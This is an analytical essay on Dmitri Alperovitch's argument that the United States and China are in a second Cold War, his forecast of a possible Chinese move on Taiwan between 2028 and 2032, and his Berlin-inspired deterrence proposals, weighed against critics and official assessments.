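# Dmitri Alperovitch on US-China competition: a second Cold War, Taiwan and the contest over computing power

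## Why does Alperovitch say the United States and China are in a second Cold War?

Dmitri Alperovitch is a Russian-born American cybersecurity entrepreneur who now chairs a think tank in Washington. He argues that the United States and China have entered a second Cold War, which he calls Cold War II. He sees it as very like the rivalry that Washington and Moscow carried on from the late 1940s to 1991 without fighting each other directly. He thinks Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, is the only place likely to turn it into a shooting war. He also expects the computing power behind artificial intelligence to do much to determine which country comes out ahead. Both claims rely on the Cold War comparison, because he takes much of his strategy from how American presidents handled the Soviet Union.

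### Career and think tank

Alperovitch emigrated from Russia in 1994, at the age of 13. In *Confronting the China Challenge, With Dmitri Alperovitch*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast recorded in April 2025, he told host James Lindsay that his alarm about China began in January 2010. Google had asked McAfee, the security company where he then worked, to help investigate a break-in. He concluded that the Chinese government had hacked dozens of companies across the economy to steal their intellectual property, and had also got into the Gmail accounts of Tibetan activists. He named the case Operation Aurora. In 2011 he briefed national security staff at the White House on a later hack, and he recalls one official telling him that "as long as they keep stealing, they can't innovate." Alperovitch disagreed because he knew that the Soviet Union had stolen the secrets of the atomic bomb and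 then designed its own hydrogen bomb.

Alperovitch co-founded the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike in 2011 and was its chief technology officer until February 2020. He and Maureen Hinman then founded the Silverado Policy Accelerator, which launched publicly in February 2021. A month later, in The Record's *CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch on his new policy accelerator*, he described its method as venture capital for policy ideas. Silverado looks for politically feasible proposals, works out which agency would have to act and under what authority, and urges both parties to support them. Its website lists its fields of work as national security, trade and industrial security, energy and resources, and cybersecurity and AI.

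Silverado discloses little about its funding, and its website's account of the organisation names no donors. Cause IQ, a service that compiles charities' tax filings, shows that contributions made up $1.38 million of Silverado's $1.386 million revenue in 2022, and that Alperovitch drew no pay. Revenue had reached $3.1 million by 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Inc*. American charities do not have to publish their donors' names, so this is not irregular. Alperovitch told The Record that other think tanks sometimes hold back because of who their funders are, and that Silverado has no commercial stake. But outsiders cannot check whether its donors have one, which matters because the tariffs and chip rules he recommends would benefit some companies at the expense of others.

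Sources also differ on his title, and "chairman" is the safer choice. Silverado Policy Accelerator's staff list, *Silverado Organization*, lists him as co-founder and chairman and Hinman as executive chair. His written statement to Congress in April 2026 still used "Executive Chairman", but the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) listed him as chairman for the same hearing.

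### Where he has made the case

His main statements, in order:

- 10 February 2021: written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Alperovitch's *Homeland Cybersecurity* (2021).
- 30 April 2024: *World on the Brink*, his book-length statement of the argument, written with the journalist Garrett Graff.
- May 2024: an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* comparing Taiwan with West Berlin. RealClearWorld's *Dmitri Alperovitch* lists what appears to be the same essay under 15 May.
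- 2024: a round of interviews about the book, including Semafor's *Dmitri Alperovitch says Washington on Cold War footing against China* (2024), ChinaTalk's *Cold War II Grand Strategy*, a Lawfare podcast by Wittes, Alperovitch and Patja (2024), *Dmitri Alperovitch on ‘World on the Brink’*, and a PBS NewsHour segment by Schifrin, Sagalyn and Dodd, *New book ‘World on the Brink’*.
- April 2025: the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, which has his fullest spoken list of parallels.
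- 16 April 2026: written testimony to the House select committee on China, Alperovitch's *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge* (2026), on chips and AI.

Alperovitch did not use the phrase "Cold War" in his written testimony to Congress in early 2021. He listed China as one of four adversaries in cyberspace, with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and most of his discussion of threats concerned a Russian operation, the breach of the software supplier SolarWinds and other firms. He wrote of a "new era of great power competition", but said little about China in particular except that its spies had also attacked through software suppliers and would learn from the Russian example. A month later he told The Record that the rise of China was the great challenge of the era, but that ransomware was the number one threat to the nation at that moment. In 2025 he recalled seeing a cold war well before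 most of the US government did, and he may have, although he had not described it that way in the 2021 testimony.

### The parallels, one by one

Alperovitch argues by accumulation. He goes through the features of the US-Soviet contest and finds a counterpart for nearly every one.

Alperovitch's first reason is that the two countries are competing for influence around the world, in Africa, Europe and the Western Hemisphere as well as Asia, and in diplomacy and technology as well as military affairs. His second is that they are in an ideological struggle, as he told ChinaTalk, though his book describes it as different from the struggle with the Soviet Union. Martin Petersen, a CIA veteran, reviewed the book for The Cipher Brief in *Tackling the China Challenge in a World on the Brink*. He reports its argument that Moscow tried to expand its power by changing governments, whereas Beijing wants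 to change the international rules that Western democracies wrote after 1945.

Both sides in the arms race are building up conventional forces, and China is rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal. In April 2025 Alperovitch put that arsenal at about 600 warheads, double the figure of a little over ten years before. He added that US intelligence expected well over 1,000 by the end of the decade, and that China ultimately wanted at least to match the roughly 1,700 warheads the United States has deployed. Other estimates support the first two figures. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also estimated 600 for January 2025, and the Pentagon's report of December 2025 put the stockpile in the low 600s and still forecast more than 1,000 by 2030. The comparison with 1,700 is less fair, since it sets China's whole stockpile against only the American warheads that are mounted on missiles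 or kept at bomber bases. China is still well behind the full US stockpile, which is about 3,700 including warheads in storage. Both arsenals are also far smaller than those of the first Cold War, when the American stockpile peaked at around 31,000 warheads and the Soviet one at around 40,000.

The space race Alperovitch describes is the competition to put people on the moon this decade, and perhaps later on Mars. The two countries are also competing for military bases, though unevenly. He lists new American access in the Philippines, reinforcement in Japan and Guam, and submarine visits to Perth in Australia, and for China, the artificial islands in the South China Sea and bases in Djibouti, Cambodia and Pakistan. However, Djibouti is the only overseas base that China openly runs as its own, and Beijing has never acknowledged one in Pakistan.

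Espionage is probably his strongest point, and the one he knows at first hand. He told Semafor that the spy war exceeds anything in the first Cold War, and, citing the FBI, he says that spying against the United States is at its highest level ever. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, suggests that theft is only one purpose of Chinese hacking. It describes an apparatus built to gain leverage in peacetime and to "wreak havoc during conflict".

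Finally, Alperovitch points to economic war, including the tariffs that Donald Trump began in 2018, Joe Biden kept and raised, and Trump raised again in 2025. Export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, are also part of this economic war. In his 2026 testimony, he compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race.

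Proxy wars were a large part of the first Cold War. Washington and Moscow armed opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, and millions died. Alperovitch's list includes no current war of this kind between American and Chinese clients.

### When it began, and how alike the two are

Alperovitch usually dates Cold War II from around 2014, early in Xi Jinping's rule. He thinks Xi dropped the old policy of concealing China's strength. But he suggested to the Council on Foreign Relations that this Cold War might have begun much earlier. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, remarked that one Cold War had ended but others had already begun, against the Third World and against socialism. In the same period Deng told the country to hide its strength and bide its time, and Alperovitch thinks Americans should have asked whom China was hiding its strength from.

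Deng's remark is weaker evidence than Alperovitch suggests. Deng was complaining of a cold war waged on countries like China, which shows that he saw the West as hostile but not that he had decided to wage one himself. The earlier date also stretches the term "cold war", because the period would then include China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and the two decades in which American companies moved much of their manufacturing to China.

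He says he expected to find the two conflicts quite different, but came to think them "almost exactly the same" while writing the book. Petersen, however, thought the finished book stressed how significantly this Cold War differs from the last, for example in China's place in the world economy. Alperovitch therefore seems to put the thesis more strongly in speech than in print. He also told ChinaTalk that China is a lot weaker than the Soviet Union was, which is a large difference if true. But Kirkus Reviews' *World on the Brink* summarises the book as a warning about a country "far more populous and efficient" than the Soviet Union.

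### The objection from trade

The main objection to calling this a second Cold War is that the American and Chinese economies are deeply entangled, whereas the American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other. Alperovitch calls the objection "nonsense", for two reasons. First, he says interdependence is shrinking because both governments are working to reduce it, and Beijing has been doing so for a decade or more. Second, he says people misremember the first Cold War, when Western lenders made massive loans to the Soviet bloc, the Soviet oil and gas industry ran on Western technology, and Moscow sold the oil and gas to Europe. He also mentions Soviet wheat exports, though from the early 1970s grain mostly went from the West to the Soviet Union. He concedes that the scale was not the same as with China, but says "the trend lines are very similar".

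The United States trades far more with China than it did with the Soviet Union. In 1979, near the end of the 1970s thaw, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged about $4.5 billion of goods, roughly 1 percent of American goods trade. US Census Bureau figures put goods trade with China at about $690 billion in 2022 and $582 billion in 2024, which was still about 11 percent of the American total. Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 figure is roughly thirty times the Soviet one. His first reply is stronger than his second. Trade with China fell again in 2025, to around $415 billion, although some of the drop probably reflects Chinese goods and parts arriving through Vietnam or Mexico. Even after that fall, China is far more important to the American economy than the Soviet Union ever was.

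Thomas Christensen, a political scientist who worked on China policy in the State Department under George W. Bush, made a fuller case against the label in his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay *There Will Not Be a New Cold War*. He argued that the US-Soviet conflict had three connected elements that the present rivalry lacks: a worldwide ideological struggle for other countries' loyalty, a world split into separate economic blocs, and opposing alliance systems of the kind that fought in Korea and Vietnam. This is a better objection than trade alone, because it concerns how the conflict is organised. Two states can have an arms race, a spy war and a tariff war without dividing the world between them. Most countries in Asia still trade heavily with China while relying on the United States for security, or try to stay on good terms with both. China's closer partnership with Russia since 2022 has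 weakened Christensen's third point somewhat, but it has not produced anything like the Warsaw Pact.

The historian Odd Arne Westad, who has written several standard works on the first Cold War, prefers to compare the United States and China to Britain and Germany before 1914 (*Sleepwalking Toward War*, 2024). Britain and Germany were close trading partners and went to war anyway. If Westad is right, economic interdependence weakens Alperovitch's analogy but is no reason to worry less.

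### What turns on the name

Alperovitch thinks the name matters because of the policies that follow from it. He wants a strategy of containment, which means checking a rival's expansion over the long run without going to war with it. Over Taiwan, that depends on deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack by making success unlikely or the consequences too severe. If deterrence holds, he hopes for détente, a lasting easing of tension between countries that remain rivals, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union reached in the 1970s.

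Alperovitch told Semafor that the Biden administration's first mistake was "not admitting that we're in a Cold War". He argued that a government that thinks it is merely competing will not consider drastic measures such as shutting down China's chip production. The record only partly supports him, because in October 2022 the administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, while insisting that it sought no new Cold War. The Cold War label does add the premise that the contest is, as Alperovitch calls it, zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. On that view, even a profitable trade is suspect if China gains more from it. He does not hold to this strictly, since he is willing to coexist with the Chinese Communist Party and expects better economic ties once the danger over Taiwan has passed.

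Others object to the policies drawn from the premise. Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former ambassador to Moscow, argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026) for something between complete containment and complete cooperation, and warns that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) charges that Silicon Valley uses the fear of China to fend off regulation at home. That may well describe some people who talk of a second Cold War, but it fits Alperovitch poorly, since he wants Washington to bar American chip companies from a large and profitable market.

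Alperovitch denies that the name is alarmist, because a Cold War leaves room for talks. The Cipher Brief's *America Needs a New National Security Act* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to discuss nuclear risk. By his standard, that meeting is not evidence for or against his view. A label that covers both confrontation and summits is hard to refute from the news, which is a reason to judge it by the structural differences that Christensen raised.

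### How reviewers received the book

Reviews were mostly favourable. Kirkus gave *World on the Brink* a starred review, the New York Journal of Books called it "well-reasoned, compellingly argued", and Petersen praised its lack of hype. The most searching review came from Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. Harris found the book's clear arguments compelling and its policy ideas coherent, but called Alperovitch's biography a selling point that sometimes becomes a weakness. The book mentions Alperovitch's telephone conversations with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and emphasises his correct prediction in December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine. Harris did not think these appeals to his background were entirely unfair, but found the book least convincing where it asserts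 rather than argues.

That criticism applies to some parts of the Cold War thesis more than others. Alperovitch investigated Chinese hacking for years, so his experience is good evidence on that subject. It offers much weaker support for the claim that the whole US-China rivalry repeats the US-Soviet one, and his correct forecast about Vladimir Putin adds little.

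## Why does he think China might move on Taiwan between 2028 and 2032?

Alperovitch thinks the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan will be highest from late 2028 to 2032. The prologue of *World on the Brink* imagines an invasion beginning on 13 November 2028, six days after the US presidential election. But in spring 2024 he said on his podcast, Geopolitics Decanted, that he did not think Xi Jinping had chosen a date yet, and that the United States could still do a lot to deter an attack.

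### Why those years

Alperovitch ends the period in 2032 because of Xi's age. He expects the Communist Party congress in autumn 2027 to give Xi another five-year term. Xi will be 79 when that term ends and may not get another. Alperovitch thinks Xi wants to be the leader who takes Taiwan, because that would put him above Mao, who never managed it.

Alperovitch bases the start date on the political calendar. Many people in Washington have worried about 2027, because US intelligence agencies concluded that Xi had ordered the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be ready to invade by then. Alperovitch thinks an attack that year is highly unlikely, since Xi will be busy securing a new term at the Party congress. He suspects that Xi gave the order partly for political reasons, so that he can tell the congress that China is now able to invade. Xi would then spend the first half of 2028 filling senior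 posts. After that Alperovitch sees an opening, with a new president possibly in office in Taiwan, the Olympics in Los Angeles, and an American election in which the sitting president cannot run.

This is plausible, but Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reached a different answer from the same calendar in One Decision's *Will China Invade Taiwan in 2026?* (2026). She also ruled out 2027 because of the congress, but she thought Beijing would avoid 2028 too, for fear that a war in an election year would give Donald Trump an excuse to stay in office. That left 2026, while Trump seemed indifferent to Taiwan, and she put the chance of an attack above 25 percent. No invasion had come by early December 2026, which does not refute an estimate of that size. Still, the calendar is weak evidence for either view if one analyst sees the 2028 election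 as an opportunity for Beijing and another sees it as a reason to wait.

Alperovitch was vaguer about timing before the book. In autumn 2022, in CyberScoop's *Dmitri Alperovitch on Taiwan, China and Putin’s probing cyberattacks*, he called an invasion "very likely" but not soon. He also said the outcome depended mostly on the Taiwanese, because a population of 23 million with proper military training could make invasion impossible. On his podcast in 2024 he gave dates without saying how likely an invasion was, so it is hard to tell whether he still thought it more likely than not.

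### What Beijing would gain

Taiwan sits in the middle of the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines that bounds China's near seas. Alperovitch suggests turning the map to put China at the top, facing the Pacific. From there Beijing sees American troops in South Korea, a fleet and marines in Japan, and nine bases open to US forces in the Philippines. He thinks China needs Taiwan to break out of this ring.

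Alperovitch also sees military value in the deep water off Taiwan's east coast. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the sea there is 12,000 feet deep, whereas the strait to the west is only about 300 feet deep, too shallow to hide a submarine. Chinese submarines based on the east coast could slip into the open Pacific and threaten the sea routes to Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. His claim that China has no deep-water port access today is too strong, because its submarine base on the island of Hainan is close to deep parts of the South China Sea. However, submarines leaving Hainan must still pass through the island chain to reach the Pacific.

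He expects that if China took Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would start deferring to Beijing, much as the Central Asian states defer to Moscow, because the United States would be too far away to matter. He does not expect Xi to go on to invade Japan. Taiwan's chip industry makes the island more valuable still. He says Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips and 40 percent of all chips, though industry counts usually put its share of total capacity closer to a fifth.

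Beijing also regards Taiwan as unfinished business from the civil war, which ended on the mainland in 1949 when the defeated Nationalists fled to the island. Alperovitch calls Beijing's historical claim to Taiwan "completely bogus" because no government has ever fully controlled both the mainland and Taiwan. His argument depends heavily on the word "fully", since the Qing dynasty governed much of Taiwan from the 1680s until it ceded the island to Japan in 1895, but never controlled all of the mountains. The dispute hardly affects his forecast, because he accepts that China's leaders believe the claim and that most Chinese people probably want Taiwan too.

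Geography and history explain why Beijing wants Taiwan, but they were the same thirty years ago. The Chinese military has changed since then. Alperovitch points to the mass construction of roll-on roll-off ships, which vehicles can drive on and off, and to new Yushen-class amphibious assault ships. He told ChinaTalk that these are for "one thing and one thing only", taking Taiwan. That goes too far, because China is the world's largest car exporter and needs roll-on roll-off ships to deliver the cars. A desert training ground in northern China is harder to explain innocently, because satellite researchers say its road layout copies the streets around Taiwan's presidential palace. The PLA is evidently practising to seize Taiwan's government, though armies rehearse many operations that their leaders never order.

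### Is Xi a gambler?

The forecast therefore depends heavily on Xi's character. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, objected to Alperovitch that Xi might not be the kind of leader who starts wars. He pointed out that Vladimir Putin used force from the beginning, in Chechnya, Georgia, Syria and Ukraine, whereas Xi had been in power for more than ten years without starting a war.

Alperovitch agreed that Putin gambles more, but said that Xi gambles too. He cited the clashes on the Indian border, the "zero Covid" lockdowns, the crackdown on China's own technology companies, and the confrontation over the Sierra Madre, a ship that the Philippines grounded on a disputed reef and keeps marines on. He also noted that before 2022 Putin had never gambled on the scale of the invasion of Ukraine. He thinks both men try for more each time a gamble succeeds.

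The point about Putin is good, because a leader's past wars are a poor guide to the size of the next one. The examples are weaker, because two are domestic policies, which Xi could reverse, as he did with zero Covid, and the other two stopped well short of war. When Schneider added that Xi had not even seized a small island, Alperovitch replied that doing so would be counterproductive "and he knows that". If so, Xi weighs the consequences before using force, which is close to Schneider's argument.

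Alperovitch's own account of the stakes also weakens the comparison with Putin, because it gives Xi more reason to be careful than Putin has. He thinks Putin's aims in Ukraine are so vague that he could stop the war at any point and declare victory, but that Xi could not do the same because everyone would see whether China had taken the island. Alperovitch expects that a failed invasion would end Xi's rule, probably end the party's rule, and lead Taiwan to declare independence.

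### The silicon shield

Alperovitch rejects the "silicon shield", the idea that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs the chips made there. He argues that Xi has repeatedly put national security ahead of the economy, for example by making life difficult for technology firms and foreign companies. He also says Xi hopes that by some point between 2028 and 2032 China will make its own chips and will no longer care much if a war destroys Taiwan's factories.

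The second reason fits badly with his other predictions. In a 2024 Quartz interview, *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'*, he said that China would need well over a decade to reproduce the whole chip supply chain, so it would not finish until after 2032. He could reply that Xi's hopes matter here more than the true state of Chinese industry, but then the forecast depends on Xi misjudging his own chipmakers.

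His argument is also in tension with his 2022 remark to CyberScoop that China would be "much less likely to invade" as long as it depended on the West for chips. The two positions are partly compatible, because the silicon shield is about losing Taiwan's factories and the earlier remark was about Western governments cutting off supplies. But if Xi cares as little about economic damage as Alperovitch now suggests, he should not much fear a cut-off either, and Alperovitch still counts on that threat to deter him.

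### How hard an invasion would be

Alperovitch told the Council on Foreign Relations that an invasion of Taiwan would probably be the most difficult military operation in human history. Typhoons cross the area from about May to October, and the winter monsoon brings high waves from November to March. Winds in the Taiwan Strait exceed 20 knots on about 150 days a year, which is rough for landing craft. The island's few usable beaches are narrow and backed by mountains, rivers and tunnels.

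For this reason, the Chinese troops in his prologue arrive by air instead of storming the beaches. They seize ports and airfields and bring in the main force through them. Mid-November falls in the stormy season, so he seems to have chosen the date for its place in the American political calendar rather than for the weather.

He compares the task with Operation Causeway, the American plan of 1944 to take the island, then called Formosa, from Japan. By his account, the plan needed 300,000 troops against 60,000 dug-in defenders and allowed for 45,000 casualties. He calls the troop figure double the D-Day force, which is about right for the 156,000 Allied troops who landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944. But more than 850,000 had landed by the end of the month, so if 300,000 was the whole force for Causeway, it would have been a smaller operation than Normandy. He also says that the Americans bypassed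 the island because it was so hard to take, but a shortage of supply and support troops while the war in Europe continued was at least as important.

The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, when it did badly in Vietnam. But Sun thinks a landing would pose "almost negligible" difficulty for Beijing if the United States stayed out, since the PLA has more than two million troops and Taiwan has at most 170,000 on active duty. Alperovitch told Schifrin and colleagues that the chance of an American president ordering US forces to fight for Taiwan was at best 50/50. If Xi makes the same estimate, Taiwan's terrain protects it less than it appears to.

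### Estimates of timing in 2026

In its Annual Threat Assessment in March, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which speaks for the US intelligence agencies, judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. It said that Beijing would prefer to avoid force, and that Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that this assessment contradicts a common interpretation of the 2027 readiness order.

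It does not contradict Alperovitch, who had also dismissed 2027 and denied that there was a set date, but it does not support his 2028 to 2032 window either, because it does not discuss that period. The only deadline it mentions is 2049, by which Beijing says unification must happen for China to achieve "national rejuvenation". Xi will probably have left power well before then, so the official goal suggests much less urgency than Xi's ambition, which Alperovitch relies on.

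Some critics thought the assessment was too relaxed. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that it understated China's Taiwan strategy, and Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, observed that Beijing may prefer peaceful means and still conclude that force is necessary. According to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the Pentagon had said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. That statement is compatible with the assessment because it concerns China's capability rather than its plans.

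Jonathan Czin, a China specialist at Brookings, says in its podcast *How secure is Taiwan?* (2026), recorded in Taipei in August, that he expects 2028 to be the next turning point because of Taiwan's presidential election, not an invasion. By then Xi will know whether he faces a president from the Kuomintang, the party friendlier to Beijing, or another from the Democratic Progressive Party, which has governed since 2016, and he may rethink his whole policy.

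Czin also described a purge that may have removed as much as 53 percent of China's high command. He reads it as a sign that Xi does not expect a crisis soon, since Xi would be unlikely to disrupt his command just before one. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist at MIT, added that commanders need time to train for such a complex operation, and that even 2028 sounded optimistic for having capable replacements in place. This is a serious problem for the early part of Alperovitch's window, although the PLA would still have several years to recover. The purge could also increase the danger. PLA generals have told Sun that they would obey an order to invade but would warn Xi of the likely outcome, and frightened successors may be less willing to warn him.

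China may also choose something other than an invasion. Talmadge doubts that an invasion is the most likely scenario, and Taiwanese officials told the group about growing pressure short of war, including Chinese coast guard activity off the island's east coast. Kapper (2026), in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*, relayed an Axios report that some Trump advisers feared a move within five years. One expert Kapper interviewed thought a blockade would suit Beijing better because it could achieve the same goals with fewer casualties. A blockade in 2030 would fit the timing of Alperovitch's forecast, but it would not be the invasion he predicted.

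### His forecasting record

Alperovitch's reputation as a forecaster comes from predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In late December 2021 he wrote in a Twitter thread that the Kremlin had already decided to invade that winter, as The Week's *How should the U.S. respond to the coming Russian invasion of Ukraine?* reported at the time. He expected the invasion in late January or possibly early February, according to the podcast Hidden Forces. In January 2022, in The Record's *Why this threat intelligence expert believes cyberattacks aren’t Ukraine’s biggest concern*, he raised his estimate of the chance of an invasion from about 70 percent in mid-December to 95 percent within two to three weeks. Russia invaded on 24 February, about five weeks after that interview.

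He was a little early, but his prediction was still impressive. The Institute for the Study of War's *ISW News Roundup* (2022) includes an excerpt in which the institute's analysts, on 11 December, judged a full invasion that winter "very unlikely". He correctly predicted that cyberattacks would play only a supporting role. But American officials had also been warning of a large Russian offensive since early December.

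On the Hidden Forces podcast, Alperovitch discussed the 2025 Iran war after the American strikes, so his comments were analysis and do not count as a second successful prediction.

Alperovitch based his Ukraine forecast on things he could observe. Russia had massed troops on the border, made demands that it could not easily drop, sent forces to Belarus and begun evacuating its embassy in Kyiv. No such signs exist for an invasion of Taiwan in 2028 or later. The people who would decide may not be in office yet, and Alperovitch says that Xi's choice will depend on how ready each side's forces are at the time. Long-range forecasting is also a different and much harder skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' political predictions over two decades, found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. The Ukraine forecast is a good reason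 to listen if Alperovitch says in 2028 that ships and troops are gathering, but it is little evidence that they will gather.

### The 5 percent argument

When Schneider asked whether there was a danger in overstating the risk, Alperovitch replied that even a 5 percent chance of an invasion would justify doing "everything in our power" to prevent it, and that this should be the main focus of American foreign policy.

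A rough calculation shows why the argument is attractive. Alperovitch told Quartz that estimates of the economic damage run as high as $10 trillion. Bloomberg Economics published a figure of that size, about a tenth of world output, in January 2024. Five percent of $10 trillion is $500 billion, more than half of the annual US defence budget, which he puts at $900 billion. The calculation leaves out the deaths and the risk of nuclear war.

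But the $500 billion is the expected cost of a war, and a measure against it is worth only as much as it lowers that figure. Each percentage point of risk is worth $100 billion. A programme that cut the chance of war from 5 to 3 percent would therefore be worth up to $200 billion, while one that alarmed Beijing and raised the chance to 7 percent would do $200 billion of expected harm, on top of what it cost. Doing "everything in our power" would include measures of both kinds. The intelligence agencies expect Beijing to consider the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention, so weapons that make an invasion look hopeless should lower the risk, while steps that look like support for formal independence could raise it.

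The argument also cannot show that Taiwan should be the top priority, because other disasters, such as a nuclear war with Russia or a severe pandemic, may be about as likely and as damaging.

On his podcast, Alperovitch defended taking many measures to deter China by comparing them with nuclear weapons. He said nobody can measure how much deterrence is enough, so the United States keeps missiles, submarines and bombers when fewer might do. This is a reasonable argument for a margin of safety, provided that the extra measures deter Beijing and do not provoke it.

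## How does he propose to deter an invasion, and what end does he foresee?

Alperovitch wants the United States and Taiwan to make an invasion look hopeless, year after year, until Beijing gives up on it. He took the idea from the Cold War crisis over Berlin and set it out in his 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, "Taiwan Is the New Berlin". If deterrence works, he foresees a long rivalry in which the Communist Party may still govern China but the risk of war is much lower.

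### What he takes from Berlin

After the Second World War, the victors divided Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In 1948 Moscow cut off the western half, and Harry Truman's government supplied it by air until the Soviets lifted the blockade the next year. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. Dwight Eisenhower refused, and Khrushchev dropped the deadline, but he renewed the demand when he met John F. Kennedy at a summit in Vienna in June 1961. On 25 July Kennedy told Americans on television that the West would treat an attack on West Berlin as an attack on all its members. He asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, including fallout shelters, and more than $3 billion for the armed forces.

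On 13 August East Germany began to build the Wall. Kennedy was relieved, because he thought Khrushchev would not need a wall if he meant to seize West Berlin. He told aides, "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war." Alperovitch infers that the détente of the 1970s could not have happened while war over Berlin remained a daily possibility. He wants a wall of weapons across the Taiwan Strait to have the same effect.

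The history fits this inference only loosely. The Cuban missile crisis came 14 months after the Wall went up, and Alperovitch traces it partly to Khrushchev's frustration over Berlin. Western firmness was probably necessary for détente, but it was not enough. Détente took another decade and had other causes, including the fright over Cuba, the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and Moscow's quarrel with China. It also required a bargain over Berlin, reached in 1971, in which Moscow guaranteed civilian access to the western part of the city.

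### A wall that Beijing would not build

Alperovitch concedes that Taiwan differs from Berlin in two ways. Taiwan matters more to China than Berlin ever did to the Soviet Union. Kennedy also promised to defend West Berlin, whereas Washington does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

A third difference weakens the comparison more. The Soviet side built the Wall to solve its own problem. Roughly three million East Germans had left since 1949, many of them through Berlin, and the Wall stopped the outflow. Khrushchev could therefore leave West Berlin alone and still gain something. Kennedy had made this easier by promising to defend only West Berlin, which implied that he would not interfere in the east. A belt of missiles around Taiwan would give Beijing no comparable gain. According to Brookings (2026), the Chinese Communist Party has always seen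 Taiwan mainly as a matter of sovereignty and of its own legitimacy, and more missiles would not satisfy it on either.

Deterrence also worked differently in Berlin. The roughly 11,000 Western troops there could not have held the city, but an attack on them would have meant war with the United States. Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that stationing American troops on Taiwan would be very provocative, and he opposes it except perhaps as a last resort if an invasion were weeks away. He wants defences that could defeat a landing. That is a sensible choice, but it means Berlin provides little evidence for his method.

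Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, draws on a different precedent, the thaw between Washington and Beijing in the 1970s. The thaw required significant compromises over Taiwan, and in 1974 the United States removed the nuclear weapons it had kept on the island. Alperovitch regards the largest compromise, Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, as a disaster. In a panel discussion with him, FDD's *Flashpoints and High Stakes* (2024), Ivan Kanapathy, who had worked on Taiwan policy at the White House, pointed out that China lacked the means to take Taiwan in those decades. The calm after 1979 therefore does not show that compromise would restrain today's much stronger China.

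### Missiles, mines and a blocked port

Alperovitch's wall would consist of anti-ship missiles, sea mines, and coastal and air defence batteries, on Taiwan and around the region. The aim is to keep Chinese forces out of Taiwan's ports and airfields. On the panel hosted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, he said Taiwan should also be ready to destroy those facilities itself, for example by sinking a container ship at the entrance to the port of Taipei. He believes a Ukrainian commander decided the battle for Kyiv in 2022 by shelling the runways at Hostomel airport without orders, and he doubts that Taiwanese officers would act as quickly. Another difficulty, according to Kanapathy, is that China could feint, provoke Taiwan into drastic defensive steps, and come back a year later.

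The weapons also have to be in Taiwan before the war starts. Kanapathy estimated that American forces would need about two months to decide, assemble and fight their way to the island. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, thought Taiwan could last only two to three weeks once the Chinese held a port and controlled the air. Taiwan has no friendly land border like Ukraine's with Poland, so resupply would be very dangerous. If both men are right, Taiwan would have to use the weapons it already had to keep China from seizing a port.

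Alperovitch thinks the Pentagon could afford this without a larger budget if it bought many cheap weapons instead of a few costly ones. His two examples, from ChinaTalk, hold up unevenly:

- **Aircraft carriers.** He says the old Nimitz class cost $4 billion a ship and the new Ford class costs nearly $14 billion, for nothing like 3.5 times the value. The first Ford did cost about $13 billion. But the last Nimitz, which the navy received in 2009, cost about $6 billion, so after inflation the new ship was closer to twice the price.
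- **Hypersonic missiles.** He puts these at about $60 million each and says that 15 Tomahawk cruise missiles at $2 million apiece could overwhelm most air defences for half the money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $41 million for a comparable hypersonic missile in 2023. Even at that price the Tomahawks would be cheaper, although they fly far more slowly and so suit fixed targets better than moving ones.

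The American war with Iran in 2026 has made the shortage of munitions worse. According to *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy*, an analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), the war has depleted weapons that a fight over Taiwan would require. The Taiwanese defence scholar Kuo Yu-jen said that American forces were firing the same missiles at Iran that Congress had approved for Taiwan, including HIMARS rockets, and that supplies were low (Wu and Lai, 2026, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*). The Pentagon does not publish how many missiles it has left, so outsiders cannot say how serious the shortage is.

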